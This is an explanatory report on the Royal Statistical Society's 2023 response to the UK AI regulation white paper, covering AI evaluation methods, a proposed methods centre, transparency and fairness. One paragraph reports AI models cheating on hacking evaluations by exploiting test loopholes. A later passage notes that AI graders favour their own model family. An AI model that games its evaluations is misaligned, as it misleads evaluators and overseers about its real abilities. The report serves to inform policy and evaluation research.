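# The Royal Statistical Society's 2023 response to the UK AI regulation white paper

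## The white paper, the consultation and the Society's submission

In March 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out the UK government's plans for regulating artificial intelligence in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). The Royal Statistical Society, the UK's professional body for statisticians and data scientists, replied with the twelve-page *RSS Response to Department for Science, Innovation and Technology White Paper* (2023), dated 21 June 2023, the day the consultation closed. The Society supported the general direction of the plans and concentrated on what it thought was missing. Above all, it wanted agreed methods for evaluating AI systems. Evaluation here means measuring how well a system works, how safe it is and what effects it has.

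In Britain, a white paper sets out a policy that ministers intend to pursue, usually before any bill goes to Parliament and often with an invitation to comment. It has no legal force. Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, presented the AI regulation white paper to Parliament on 29 March 2023. The government had outlined the same approach in a 2022 policy paper. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a later research overview of British AI policy, places the UK between the European Union, which was more cautious, and the United States, which was less willing to address risks.

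### Five principles and no new regulator

The government proposed five principles for AI across the economy. AI systems should be safe, secure and robust, and they should be fair. Organisations should be suitably open about their systems and able to explain them, and someone should be clearly accountable for each system. The fifth principle, contestability and redress, means that people harmed by an AI system should be able to challenge the outcome and obtain a remedy. Existing regulators would interpret the principles within their own remits. For example, the data protection regulator would work out what fairness requires in the handling of personal data, and the financial regulator would work out what it requires in lending.

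The principles would have no statutory force at first. Ministers expected to legislate later, when parliamentary time allowed, to give regulators a duty to have due regard to the principles. A regulator would then have to show that it had taken the principles into account, but would not have to introduce measures to implement every one. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) also left open the option of not legislating at all if its monitoring showed that regulators were managing well enough without the duty.

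Central government would keep some tasks, at least at first. Officials would monitor whether the framework worked, assess existing and emerging AI risks across the economy, and support sandboxes, which are supervised settings where firms can try out products with regulators' help before full release. DSIT called these tasks central functions and intended them to coordinate the work of the many separate regulators.

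Ministers had a serious case for this design. The danger of an AI system depends heavily on its use. In her foreword, Donelan gave the example of a chatbot that summarises a long article and the same technology giving medical advice. A single rule for the technology would be too strict for the summary or too lax for the advice. The regulators who already supervise each use are therefore well placed to judge its risks, whereas a new AI regulator would have to learn medicine, aviation and banking from the beginning. The speed of change was also a reason to hold back on legislation. A detailed act passed in 2023 would have fixed that year's understanding of the technology in law, and DSIT warned that rigid requirements could hinder innovation and make it harder to respond to later advances.

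DSIT still saw reasons to regulate AI. Companies had told the government that the existing patchwork of laws left them uncertain, and DSIT considered public trust necessary for wide adoption.

Coordination between regulators was the white paper's weak point. DSIT rejected a new cross-sector regulator because it would bring "complexity and confusion" and undermine the existing ones. The legal scholar Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do*, replied that this presumes a new regulator could not coordinate with the others, even though the design relies on regulators coordinating with each other. This rebuts DSIT's reason but does not show that a new regulator would have done better. The journal article *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* was more favourable. It found that the sector-led approach could support governance suited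 to each context, but raised a concern about the emphasis coming from central government.

The argument for regulating AI by context is also weaker for foundation models, which developers train on very large amounts of data and others can adapt to many tasks. A fault in one model can affect several sectors at once, and no sector's regulator oversees the developer. The government accepted much of this in its reply to the consultation, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). It wrote that highly capable general-purpose systems pose particular challenges to a context-based framework, and set out a case for binding requirements on the few organisations that develop them.

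### What the Society sent

The Society had over 10,000 members when it responded. It sets professional standards, awards chartered status and accredits university statistics degrees, according to its *RSS Position Paper* (2025), a later comment on government AI plans. Its interest in the white paper was partly professional. It told DSIT that evaluation is a core part of what statisticians do, and offered its networks of specialists to help. The Society was recommending more of its own members' work, which is a reason to discount its advice somewhat, but those members also knew more than most respondents about how measurement goes wrong.

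Government policy, the Society wrote, was "broadly well-intentioned and heading in the right direction". It gave an unusual reason for not going through the proposals one by one, which was that events had already outpaced parts of them. Since March the Prime Minister had spoken of making the UK the home of global AI safety regulation, and the government had announced a Foundation Model Taskforce. Sanchez-Graells remarked in the same week of June that the biggest developments in British AI regulation were taking place outside the arrangements in the white paper. The Society therefore gave most of its attention to four gaps:

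- investment in evaluation methods, with a new centre for AI evaluation methodology;
- a government-funded unit of open source software developers;
- stronger government leadership that draws on organisations with deep expertise;
- strategic direction, where the Society acknowledged that policy seemed to have moved since March.

Of the four, the Society gave the most space in its opening argument to evidence standards and evaluation methods, which it called the most important issue that the white paper failed to address. It gave strategic direction no paragraph of its own after the introduction. The rest of the document answers most of the consultation's 33 questions in numbered replies, some of them a single sentence long.

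The Society and the government agreed that AI should be judged by how people use it and by the consequences, and the Society welcomed the attempt to act before a disaster made action unavoidable. Its numbered replies were much blunter than its introduction. Asked whether the framework struck the right balance, it answered that the approach was "far too strongly focused on self-contained individual consumer technology" and neglected systems that work out of sight or that one business sells to another. It found the plan for monitoring the framework unclear and doubted that the monitoring would catch problems early. The Society suggested that one of the research councils fund a serious academic project to measure the framework's effects. It also called government "deficient" on oversight.

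There is no good evidence that the Society softened its view of the white paper between March and June 2023. That spring, Sanchez-Graells listed it, with the Public Law Project and the Ada Lovelace Institute, among bodies whose initial reactions had been critical, "to different degrees", of the white paper's lack of regulatory ambition. He did not quote the Society, so the listing is weak evidence of its tone. The Society's catalogue of its policy papers, *Data science and AI*, has no entry on the white paper earlier than the June submission. The criticism Sanchez-Graells described would also fit that submission quite well, since the Society argued there that dividing the work among existing regulators did not meet the scale of the challenge.

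The submission was less welcoming than the Royal Academy of Engineering's response to the white paper, but less blunt than the RSS Data Science & AI Section had been about an earlier policy. In the *Academy comments on new AI white paper*, Nick Jennings welcomed the five principles as covering the core requirements of well-governed AI. The Section, a specialist group within the Society, had called the government's emerging National AI Strategy "out of step with the needs of the nation's technical community".

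### How the government counted the answers

The consultation ran for twelve weeks. It covered the principles, the duty on regulators, the central functions, legal responsibility, foundation models and a sandbox, according to the official consultation page, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI regulation* (2023). People could reply through an online survey, by email or by post. Officials then removed 33 duplicates and 17 blank or spam responses.

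| Route | Received | Removed | Analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online survey | 232 | 23 | 209 |
| Email | 177 | 27 | 150 |
| Total | 409 | 50 | 359 |

Twelve of the 33 questions were closed and had a fixed scale of answers. When an emailed submission addressed one of these in prose, officials placed it on the scale by hand. The other 21 questions invited free text, and officials read and coded each reply. DSIT reported the results using terms it had roughly defined. "Some" meant between a tenth and a fifth of respondents, "many" meant a large group that fell short of half, "a few" meant fewer than "some", and "a small number" meant under ten people or organisations.

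This kind of method records how many respondents held a view, but little about how good their reasons were. A learned society with 10,000 members counts once, the same as a private individual. Several organisations in the creative industries sent identical or nearly identical letters about copyright, and DSIT counted each of them like any other response. DSIT noted that the sample might not represent public opinion. The difficulty for the Society was that a technical proposal that occurs mainly to statisticians will appear in such a summary as the view of "a few" or of "one respondent", if it appears at all.

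A change in the wording of the questions also makes the results harder to interpret. On 4 July 2023, almost two weeks after the consultation had closed, DSIT corrected the list printed in the white paper. Question 1 had asked whether requiring organisations to make clear when they use AI would "adequately ensure transparency", and the corrected version asks whether it would "improve transparency". The Society had answered the original question, saying that the requirement would be sufficient only for services sold directly to consumers. Because a measure can improve transparency without ensuring it, if an official coded the Society's reply as disagreement, that code is right for the original question but probably wrong for the corrected one, which DSIT printed above the results.

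### Tracing the Society's influence

Annex B of the government response lists 207 respondents, including related bodies such as the Office for Statistics Regulation and the Operational Research Society, but not the Royal Statistical Society. The omission does not show that the Society's submission went unread. DSIT named only people and organisations who had used the online survey and agreed to its privacy terms, which covered all but two of the 209 online responses it analysed. It published no list of the 150 emailed responses. The Society's submission is a formatted document with its own numbered paragraphs, so the Society may well have emailed it, in which case Annex B would not list it.

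Officials included 66 emails that followed the order of the questions in their figures, along with the survey responses. Another 84 emails went beyond the questions or did not refer to them, and officials used these only in the written summaries. The Society's document has features of both groups, because it argues for its priorities at length before it turns to the questions. If officials had put it with the 66, its main proposals would have registered mostly where the Society repeated them under a numbered question, as it did with leadership under question 10 and evaluation under question 12.

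The question-by-question summaries in Annex C contain one possible reference to the Society's submission. Under question 1, DSIT reported that one respondent (DSIT uses "one" to mean exactly one) thought the measure "assumes a single actor" in the supply chain can have "adequate visibility" of many different stages and uses. The Society had objected to the same proposal in similar words, saying that "it assumes visibility of all processes".

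The two objections nevertheless differ. The Society thought a disclosure rule would do too little for people who do not know that businesses are passing their data to one another. DSIT placed the anonymous remark in a paragraph about respondents who feared that a blanket rule would be too burdensome, especially for low-risk applications. An official may have put the Society's point in the wrong place, or someone else may have made a different point in similar words. The government response does not show which.

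Even if a government measure exactly matched one of the Society's requests, that would not show that the submission led to it. Besides receiving written answers, DSIT heard from 364 people at roundtables, workshops and meetings, any of whom might have made the same suggestion, and ministers may have settled on some measures before the submission arrived. The government response does not attribute any argument to the Society. A comparison can therefore show only whether the government adopted each of the Society's requests, and in what form.

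## Evaluating AI systems: the case for a methods centre

The Royal Statistical Society's main argument started from the growing number of businesses that would want to adopt AI systems and would need an agreed way to find out what effects those systems had. The Society wrote that users should be able to judge both a developer's claims about a system and the system's conclusions in a specific situation. Users may be able to do one but not the other. For example, a hospital may have good reason to believe that its software finds nine tumours in ten, but still not know how far to trust an alert about one patient.

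The Society thought the white paper's principles depended on evaluation too. Safety and effectiveness are fairly familiar things to measure, but fairness between groups is harder to define in measurable terms. Nobody can hold a developer to account or obtain redress without evidence of what the system did.

The Society therefore urged the government to invest in a centre for AI evaluation methodology, which would study how to design, analyse and report such measurements. In its answers to questions 12 and 12.1, it said that bodies such as the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, were already developing standards, and that regulators in each sector were better placed to set the stages of a review. It argued that work on methods "should be more ambitious" and follow the model of research centres in clinical trials methodology. It wanted the research councils,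 which distribute public research money at arm's length from ministers, to fund it jointly as a standing investment.

The Society did not explain why the state should pay, but a good reason is that private firms will tend to spend too little on methods that everyone could share. A company that develops a better test cannot easily stop its competitors using it, and a stricter test may make the company's own product look worse.

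### Three precedents from medicine

The Society wrote that without proper evaluation, AI would be in a similar position to medicine before the thalidomide disaster, when claims about drugs rested on "authority rather than evidence". Thalidomide, a sedative sold in the late 1950s and early 1960s, including to pregnant women for nausea, caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. The disaster is a strong precedent for requiring evidence before a product goes on sale, but a weaker one for a methods centre. British researchers had published a randomised trial of the antibiotic streptomycin in 1948, so doctors already knew how to run controlled trials when thalidomide came out, but the law did not oblige manufacturers to run them.

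The NHS Health Technology Assessment programme, which began in 1993, is closer to what the Society wanted. In the early 1990s, funders were paying for many trials, but there was no clear centre of expertise on how to weigh the resulting evidence on costs and benefits. The Society called the programme "a massive success" but gave no figures. As well as studying methods, the programme pays for trials of treatments. *The Paediatric Intensive Care Adaptive Platform Trial (PIVOTAL)* describes one that it funds in children's intensive care, which began in January 2025. An AI equivalent would commission tests of real products in hospitals, schools and benefit offices, and would probably cost far more than a centre that studies how to design such tests.

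The Society's third example was RECOVERY, the British trial of treatments for patients in hospital with Covid-19. RECOVERY was a platform trial, which means researchers could add treatments and drop ineffective ones while it ran. It showed that hydroxychloroquine did not work and that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, did. According to the review *Severe COVID-19*, 22.9% of the 2,104 patients who received dexamethasone died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of the 4,321 who received usual care. That is about one death fewer for every 36 patients treated, a difference too small for any doctor to notice on a ward. *Dexamethasone for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort* reports that, in the trial, the risk of death fell by 18% among patients receiving oxygen only and by 36% among those on ventilators.

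The Society wrongly credited the RECOVERY trial with showing the effectiveness of "high dose dexamethasone". The dose was 6 mg a day, and *Dexamethasone Treatment for Covid-19, a Curious Precedent Highlighting a Regulatory Gap* notes that an early version of the protocol listed the treatment as "low-dose corticosteroids". RECOVERY later tested higher doses. *Higher dose corticosteroids in hospitalised COVID-19 patients requiring ventilatory support (RECOVERY)* reports that, among patients on no oxygen or simple oxygen, 123 of 659 on the higher dose died within 28 days (19%), against 75 of 613 on usual care (12%). The trial's independent monitoring committee recommended stopping that comparison in May 2022, more than a year before the Society wrote.

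The Society also said that RECOVERY used "adaptive randomisation". In response-adaptive randomisation, researchers assign more new patients to whichever treatment seems to be working best so far. RECOVERY kept the odds of being assigned to each treatment fixed, as *Should RECOVERY have used response adaptive randomisation?* explains.

These errors are embarrassing in a document about standards of evidence, but they do not weaken the precedent. The true account of the dose is arguably a better example than the one the Society gave. Usual care by then included low-dose steroids, so the later comparison showed that a higher dose of an effective treatment could do harm. Nobody could safely have assumed this or ruled it out without a randomised comparison.

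### How far AI resembles a drug

Part of the comparison with medicine holds well. Drug companies and AI developers both have a financial interest in their own claims. Many useful effects are small and hard to separate from chance without a comparison group. Researchers can randomly assign doctors to work with or without an AI tool and compare how their patients fare, much as they would with a new pill.

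A drug remains the same compound, whereas a developer can update an AI model after release. Even if the model does not change, the people and data it deals with may. In its August 2026 letter to the Minister for AI, *AI policy and the role of statistics in evaluation and regulation*, the Royal Statistical Society wrote that AI systems "are not static technologies" and can behave differently in use from how they behaved in testing. A single trial before release is therefore a poor model for evaluating AI, and the continuing surveillance of medicines already on the market is a better one.

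Regulators also license a drug for stated conditions, but a general-purpose model has too many uses to test one by one. Tests can be hard to repeat as well. In the Royal Statistical Society's *A conversation with the RSS Head of Policy*, Jonathan Everett pointed out that outside researchers may lack access to a company's model or the computing power to run it, and that outputs can vary between users. The variation is the easier problem, because statisticians have long experience of dealing with variation between patients.

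An AI model can exploit the test itself, a problem with no real equivalent in medicine. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests the most advanced models, reported cheating in all of its evaluations of models' hacking ability. A high score could then reflect a loophole in the test instead of the skill the evaluators wanted to measure.

These differences make it unwise to copy the clinical trial unchanged, but they strengthen the case for research on methods. If medicine's methods suited AI as they are, the government could require developers to use them and would have little need for a new centre.

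### A £10 million Centre for AI Evaluation

In September 2023, the Royal Statistical Society asked for an initial £10 million for its proposed Centre for AI Evaluation. It made the request in *RSS Evidence for Communications and Digital Lords Select Committee Inquiry* (2023), its submission to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry into large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The centre would develop methods through practical work, such as helping public sector teams decide whether and how to use an AI model. The Society did not break down the £10 million or say how many years it should cover.

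The Society listed six weaknesses in how researchers were evaluating generative AI:

- Tests concentrated on narrow tasks and could miss how a model performed more broadly.
- Without standard criteria, readers could not easily compare the results of different studies.
- Test data often failed to reflect the variety of real language, so models that did well on artificial data struggled in practice.
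- Many evaluations were single checks before release, although performance changes over time.
- Regulators, product designers and members of the public needed results in different forms, and evaluators found this hard to provide.
- Methods for assessing bias often missed its subtler forms.

A methods centre could make real progress on most of these, for example by publishing common criteria and building more realistic test data. It could do less about fairness. A statistician can measure whether a system makes more mistakes about one group than another, but which inequalities are acceptable is partly a political and moral question.

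The Society's example of the need for evaluation was software that reads medical images. This software must be at least as accurate as doctors, who also make mistakes, and must cope with images that vary greatly. It must also balance sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it identifies, against specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. The Society gave no numbers, but an invented example shows why this balance matters. Suppose a hospital runs 10,000 scans, 1% of the patients have the disease, and the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

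| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software raises an alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Software raises no alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The software finds 90 cases, misses 10 and raises 495 false alarms, so only about 15% of its 585 alarms are right. Its overall accuracy is about 95%, but a program that answered "no disease" every time would be right for about 99% of patients without ever finding a case.

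In a specialist clinic where 20% of 10,000 patients had the disease, the same software would correctly identify 1,800 of them and raise 400 false alarms, so about 82% of its alarms would be right. The developer's figures for sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places, but an alarm is much more likely to be right in the clinic. This is why the Society wanted users to be able to judge a conclusion in its specific situation as well as the developer's general claims.

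Of the 10,000 scans, only those of the 100 diseased patients provide evidence about sensitivity. Detecting 90 of those 100 cases is compatible with a true rate from about 83% to 94%, using a standard 95% confidence interval. A hospital that saw only the headline figure would not know whether to expect 6 or 17 missed cases in every 100 diseased patients.

The hospital's requirements should also depend on how it uses the software. The Society noted that a system that only answers "yes", "no" or "maybe" needs to meet different requirements from one that makes a recommendation to a doctor.

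### The AI Safety Institute

In November 2023, before it answered the consultation, the government turned its Foundation Model Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, an evaluation body but not the kind the Society had proposed. The Society had told the Lords that the Taskforce's priority access to companies' models was welcome but did not "meet the scale of the challenge". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology asked the institute to develop and carry out evaluations of advanced AI, conduct basic research on AI safety, and share information with governments, companies, academics and the public.

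DSIT's summary of the answers to question 12 does not mention a methods centre. It reports that around a third of respondents wanted training and educational resources, and nearly a quarter wanted guidance from regulators.

The institute differed most from the Society's proposal in its scope. DSIT said the institute would focus on the most advanced AI, including future developments, because developers were building powerful systems faster than the government could understand them. That is a good reason to start with the most advanced models, but the Society was worried about the many businesses that would use AI for ordinary purposes. The institute's work would usually not cover tools that sort job applications, so it would not help an employer choose one.

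The two were closer in their planned work, since the institute would research techniques and develop tests as well as carry out evaluations. DSIT wrote that the institute was not a regulator and would not designate any system as "safe", because it was unclear whether available techniques could justify doing so. This limit was sensible, and it supported the Society's complaint that evaluation methods were inadequate.

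On independence, the Society had proposed funding through the research councils, whereas the institute was part of DSIT and relied on voluntary cooperation from AI companies. The institute's position in government probably also helped it, since leading companies had promised it priority access to their systems, which a university centre might have struggled to obtain.

For AI in ordinary use, DSIT relied on technical standards and on assurance, which means checking a system and communicating the results so that others can decide whether to trust it. It pointed to the AI Standards Hub, which provides training and information on international standards, and to a collection of real examples of assurance techniques. It also promised an introductory guide to assurance. These could help a business find and apply existing methods, but the Society had asked for new methods to be developed.

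### Statistics at the institute since 2024

The government renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its staff have since published the kind of statistical research that the Society wanted. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) criticises the common practice of declaring the model with the highest average score the best. It gives the example of a safety rule that treats a model as worrying once it answers more than 25% of a test correctly. A model scoring 24.9% is hardly less dangerous than one scoring 25.1%, and a single score does not show how much of either result might be due to chance.

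The uncertainty in a model's score can be very large. If a model completed 5 of 20 tasks, its score would be 25%, but a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 11% to 47%. Small samples are common in tests of AI agents because a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

Luettgau and colleagues proposed a method that makes better use of limited data. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, they start from an equation for the probability of success, p:

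log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁X₁ + … + βₖXₖ

The X terms describe the conditions of the test, such as which model took it and how hard the task was, and the β terms measure how much each condition matters. The logarithm keeps the estimated probability between 0 and 1. The analysis then accounts for how test data are grouped, with repeated attempts at each question, questions within subjects and subjects within domains. If a model has attempted 200 reasoning tasks but only 10 coding tasks, the reasoning results also inform the estimate for coding, and they do so more strongly when performance tends to be similar across domains. The method is Bayesian, so analysts state their assumptions in advance as probabilities and update them with the data. This helps when data are scarce, but it requires judgement about the starting assumptions and careful checks that the calculation has worked.

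The AI Security Institute's other work covers several of the problems the Society raised. Its *Science of Evaluations* page lists a 2025 protocol for drawing out a model's full abilities, guidance on reading the records that agents leave, and a statistical framework for checking AI systems that mark other systems' answers. The institute explained that some studies have found these automatic graders give higher marks to models from their own family and may prefer longer answers. The framework estimates the graders' reliability and the models' performance together. In 2026 the institute released a tool that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough.

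Most of this research is useful for less advanced models too, and anyone can use the HiBayES software. The institute's own testing is narrower. Its listed publications up to October 2026 mostly cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and models acting against their users' intentions, with exceptions such as a pilot study of whether AI makes workers more productive at common tasks.

The institute has not produced an agreed methodology, and statisticians may never fully agree on one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces another software tool for analysing AI evaluations. It uses frequentist methods, which are judged by how often they would give the right answer over many repeated samples. The paper also describes the advantages of Bayesian methods, especially in small studies, and calls statistics "rife with controversy". It raises the question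 of whether people would ignore uncertainty even if evaluators calculated it well, but does not test this. A centre could still set minimum requirements, such as reporting a margin of error, without settling the dispute between frequentists and Bayesians.

### From a new centre to a wider institute, and back

In January 2025 the Society commented on the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, a strategy for expanding AI in the British economy. It did not repeat its request for a separate evaluation centre. It said that most organisations would use ready-made models instead of developing their own, and that nearly all would need to evaluate the models they used, from initial selection through to daily operation. It thought the plan gave too little attention to the risk of wasting money on unsuitable models. It asked for investment in assurance tools and for more detail on how the institute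 would develop the ability to evaluate the most advanced models.

The Society also suggested making the institute a statutory body, responsible for ensuring that all AI in the UK, or run on UK citizens' data, was ethical and open to audit. This went far beyond its 2023 proposal for a methods centre. The earlier proposal was more practical, because a methods centre would help others to judge AI systems, whereas the statutory body would have to judge a vast number of systems itself, using methods that the Society considered inadequate.

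A year later the government funded something much closer to it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), records a direct award of £10.5 million before tax to the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) for April 2026 to March 2030. The centre is to help create new testing tools, research good practice and performance measures, support companies that develop assurance products, and share knowledge across the field. In the laboratory's *NPL to establish new Centre for AI Measurement*, its chief executive, Peter Thompson, said the centre would become "an independent national resource".

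The sum is almost the same as the Society's figure of £10 million, and the work overlaps heavily with what it requested in 2023. According to the National Physical Laboratory's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, the centre will develop methods for defining what a test measures, quantifying uncertainty and producing comparable evidence of how systems perform in practice.

The centre matches the Society's proposal less closely in other respects. The contract is for research with "a focus on highly capable AI systems", so the simpler software that many organisations use may again receive less attention. The money comes from a four-year government contract, not a standing research council investment. In 2023 the Society had also mentioned NPL's standards work before calling for something more ambitious. Still, a national measurement institute has long experience of quantifying uncertainty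 and less commercial interest in the results than a developer. NPL scheduled the official launch for 10 November 2026, so it is too early to judge the centre by its results.

The Society continued to ask for investment after the government announced the centre. In *AI is Statistics* (March 2026), it called the evaluation of large language models "fragmented, model dependent and inadequate" and asked the government to fund new statistical methods jointly with industry and academia. The paper's section on evaluation does not mention the Centre for AI Measurement. In the paper, the Society also welcomed priority access for the Foundation Model Taskforce, which had been renamed more than two years earlier, so it had evidently reused some of its 2023 evidence without updating it. The paper is therefore a poor guide to how much had changed. The August 2026 letter is better evidence of the Society's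 current view. It told the minister that Britain's regulatory framework had developed more quickly than the methods and skills needed to evaluate AI.

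## Transparency, data and redress

Evidence about an AI system is of little use to people who do not know the system has affected them. The Royal Statistical Society thought requiring organisations to disclose their use of AI would be enough only when they deal directly with consumers. When businesses trade with one another, the people whose data they use "do not always have sight of that fact", and they will not see a notice on a website they never visit.

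The Society proposed that organisations carry out risk assessments when they use AI. These would identify the people who might be affected and provide a way to alert them if necessary. This is a better starting point than a notice, because the organisation has to consider whom its system affects. It could also be expensive, since a company may train a model on the records of millions of people. The Society did not say how serious a risk would have to be before an organisation had to contact the people affected.

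### A credit decision

The Society also listed three things that an organisation should disclose:

- the data that go into the system, including their provenance and the legal basis for using them;
- the code that turns the data into outputs;
- the use that people make of those outputs, both for individuals and for groups.

An invented example shows what these would add to a label. A bank refuses a woman's loan application. It buys its credit scores from a software company, which trained its model on old loan records from several lenders and address histories from a data broker. The bank's website has a notice that it uses AI. From this she learns that a program played some part in the decision, but not that another company built it, what information it had about her, or whether anyone at the bank looked at her application.

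If the bank disclosed the data, she might find that the broker had attached a previous tenant's debt to her name, and she could ask for a correction. The code might show that the model gives lower scores to people who move house often. If the bank explained how it uses the scores, she would learn whether a low score leads to automatic refusal or only to a closer review by staff. She might also learn that the bank charges higher interest in whole districts where scores are low.

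The borrowers in the old loan records are in a worse position than the applicant. Their repayments shaped the model, but they may never have dealt with this bank and so would have no reason to read its notice.

Code is the least useful of these disclosures for an applicant. The same training program can produce a fair model from one set of data and an unfair model from another, and the finished model is often a very long list of numbers. An applicant would gain more from a short statement of the main reasons for the refusal. Many respondents told DSIT that complex technical information should go to regulators and independent verifiers instead of the public. The Society's proposal is compatible with this view because it did not specify who should see each disclosure.

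A loan applicant's legal rights now depend on how the bank uses an AI score. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that since 5 February 2026 people have had specific safeguards against significant decisions that a computer makes alone using personal data. They can obtain information about the decision, make representations, ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards do not apply if a person is meaningfully involved in the decision, even where AI strongly influences it. If a loan officer seriously considers the score before refusing, the applicant loses these safeguards, and she cannot learn this from a label that mentions only "AI".

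### Intelligent transparency

The Society wanted organisations to publish evidence that their systems work, following "the standards of intelligent transparency", by which it meant being proactively open, clear and accessible. The phrase echoes the "intelligent accountability" that the philosopher Onora O'Neill called for in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures. She argued that publishing more information does not in itself give people better reasons to trust an institution, and that large amounts of unsorted material can confuse them. A Royal Society working group to which she belonged later set out four requirements for openness in science: people should be able to find, understand, assess and use the information. A bank that put a 200-page technical file on its website would meet only the first requirement for most of its customers.

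The Society suggested that a practical way to explain an AI system was to set out how it was adaptive and how it was autonomous, the two features the government used to define AI. DSIT's glossary says an adaptive system can find patterns and make decisions in ways its programmers did not directly envisage, and an autonomous one can act without a person's express intent or oversight. A bank, for example, could explain that nobody chose to penalise frequent movers, that its model found the pattern in old records, and that the model refuses low scorers without human review.

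The Society also wanted organisations to test such explanations on users with a wide range of data literacy, because some consumer information is already "overwhelmingly detailed". This was among its most practical and cheapest suggestions. The bank could show a draft notice to a few hundred customers and count how many could say why it might refuse them and how to object. The Society was less hopeful about official information campaigns, and doubted that the consumers who needed them would trust more government activity.

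### Publishing harms like side effects

On redress, the Society again used medicine as an example. A drug's label describes its potential harms, how often to expect them and when a patient should not take the drug. The Society thought information about harms from AI should be shared too, and proposed limiting what anyone could withhold from the public once a victim had obtained redress. A company can currently settle a complaint on condition of secrecy, so the next person with the same complaint has to start again.

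Published settlements would warn people about kinds of harm but, unlike a drug label, could not show how often each occurs. Forty settled complaints would be alarming if the system had made 1,000 decisions (4%) and much less so if it had made a million (0.004%). Settlements would also leave out everyone who never discovered that AI was involved. An equivalent of the drug label would need the systematic evaluation that the Society asked for elsewhere. Publication could also lead companies to fight claims they might otherwise have settled quietly, a risk the Society did not discuss.

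The Society's other example was the Post Office, which prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters over shortfalls that appeared in its faulty accounting software. The Society concluded that suitable laws need suitable processes to uphold them. The case is also strong evidence against relying on labels, because the subpostmasters knew they were using a computer system but lacked evidence of its errors.

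### Fairness, groups and dignity

According to the white paper, AI systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly against individuals or create unfair market outcomes. The Society objected that this definition of fairness was "so unspecific" that it might not protect vulnerable groups. To see the difficulty in the case of the bank's model, suppose that 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and that the model approves 90% of those in each group who would repay and 10% of those who would not.

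| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 800 | 500 |
| Applicants who would default | 200 | 500 |
| Approved and would repay | 720 | 450 |
| Approved and would default | 20 | 50 |
| Share of applicants approved | 74% | 50% |
| Share of approved who default | 2.7% | 10% |

The model is as accurate for good borrowers in one group as in the other, and the same is true for bad borrowers, which is one reasonable meaning of fairness. But it approves far fewer people in group B, and those it does approve default almost four times as often. The bank could equalise the approval rates only by accepting more people who will default or refusing more who would repay. The white paper's definition of fairness does not settle which of these differences matters.

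The government had a fair reason to avoid a single formula because the right measure may differ between lending, recruitment and medicine. Regulators still have to choose a measure for each use, or a firm can report whichever one makes its product look best. The Society expected people to test legal definitions of fairness and bias, and thought the results would depend heavily on what information challengers could get.

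The response also said the five principles focused too much on individuals and consumers, when AI might transform whole sectors and several systems might interact. For example, if most lenders used the same credit model and it underestimated a group's creditworthiness, that group could lose access to loans almost everywhere, even though no single refusal looked unusual. An applicant who won an appeal would get her loan, but the model would keep scoring everyone else the same way.

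The Society said in a single sentence that the principles overlooked human dignity. It may have meant that people can reasonably object to a machine deciding their case without a hearing, even if the decision is accurate. Many other respondents wanted the principles to include human rights and human flourishing. DSIT declined to add human rights because regulators already had to follow the laws that protect them. That reason is weaker for dignity, which the Human Rights Act does not list as a separate right. On group effects, DSIT said that its central risk assessment would capture systemic risks and wider effects on society.

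### Data quality

In its 2023 response, the Society touched on data quality in several answers but made no separate argument about it. It asked for disclosure of where data came from, which would help outsiders look for errors but would not show whether the data were any good. It also noted that language models sometimes cite sources that do not exist, an output error that can occur even when the training data are sound.

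The Society's most useful point about data appeared in an answer about sandboxes. Some firms, for instance in general insurance and consumer credit, do not routinely collect data on protected characteristics, which are traits covered by equality law, such as race, sex and disability. A bank that does not know which applicants belong to group B cannot produce the table above. It may be discriminating without knowing it, and a rejected applicant will find the discrimination very hard to prove. The Society raised the problem of unrepresentative test data only later, in its evidence to the Lords.

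Other respondents asked for a principle on data quality, about as many as wanted the principles to address operational resilience. DSIT replied that the existing principles covered resilience and data protection, and pointed to data protection law and the regulator's guidance on it. That did not really answer the request, because the law requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, but accurate records can still form a misleading sample. For example, a bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Its records may all be correct, but they don't show whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and a model trained on them may repeat the bank's old mistakes.

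### The government's rule for its own departments

DSIT's firmest commitment on transparency was to require government departments to use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), which it planned to extend to other public bodies over time. The standard, which dates from 2021, is a template for publishing how and why an organisation uses algorithmic tools in its decisions. Officials revised it in March 2024 to separate information about models from information about datasets, according to the Responsible Tech Adoption Unit's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2024). The change made it easier to record an off-the-shelf model that several departments use for different purposes. It resembles the Society's distinction between code and data.

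The bank in the example would not have to publish a record, because it is a private company. DSIT was exploring duties to disclose training data, but only for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, so these would probably not apply to the company that sold the credit scores either. DSIT planned a scheme setting a minimum standard of good practice for firms selling AI, and said it would consult on making this compulsory for suppliers to the public sector. It also promised to explore how authors and other rights holders could find out whether developers had used their work.

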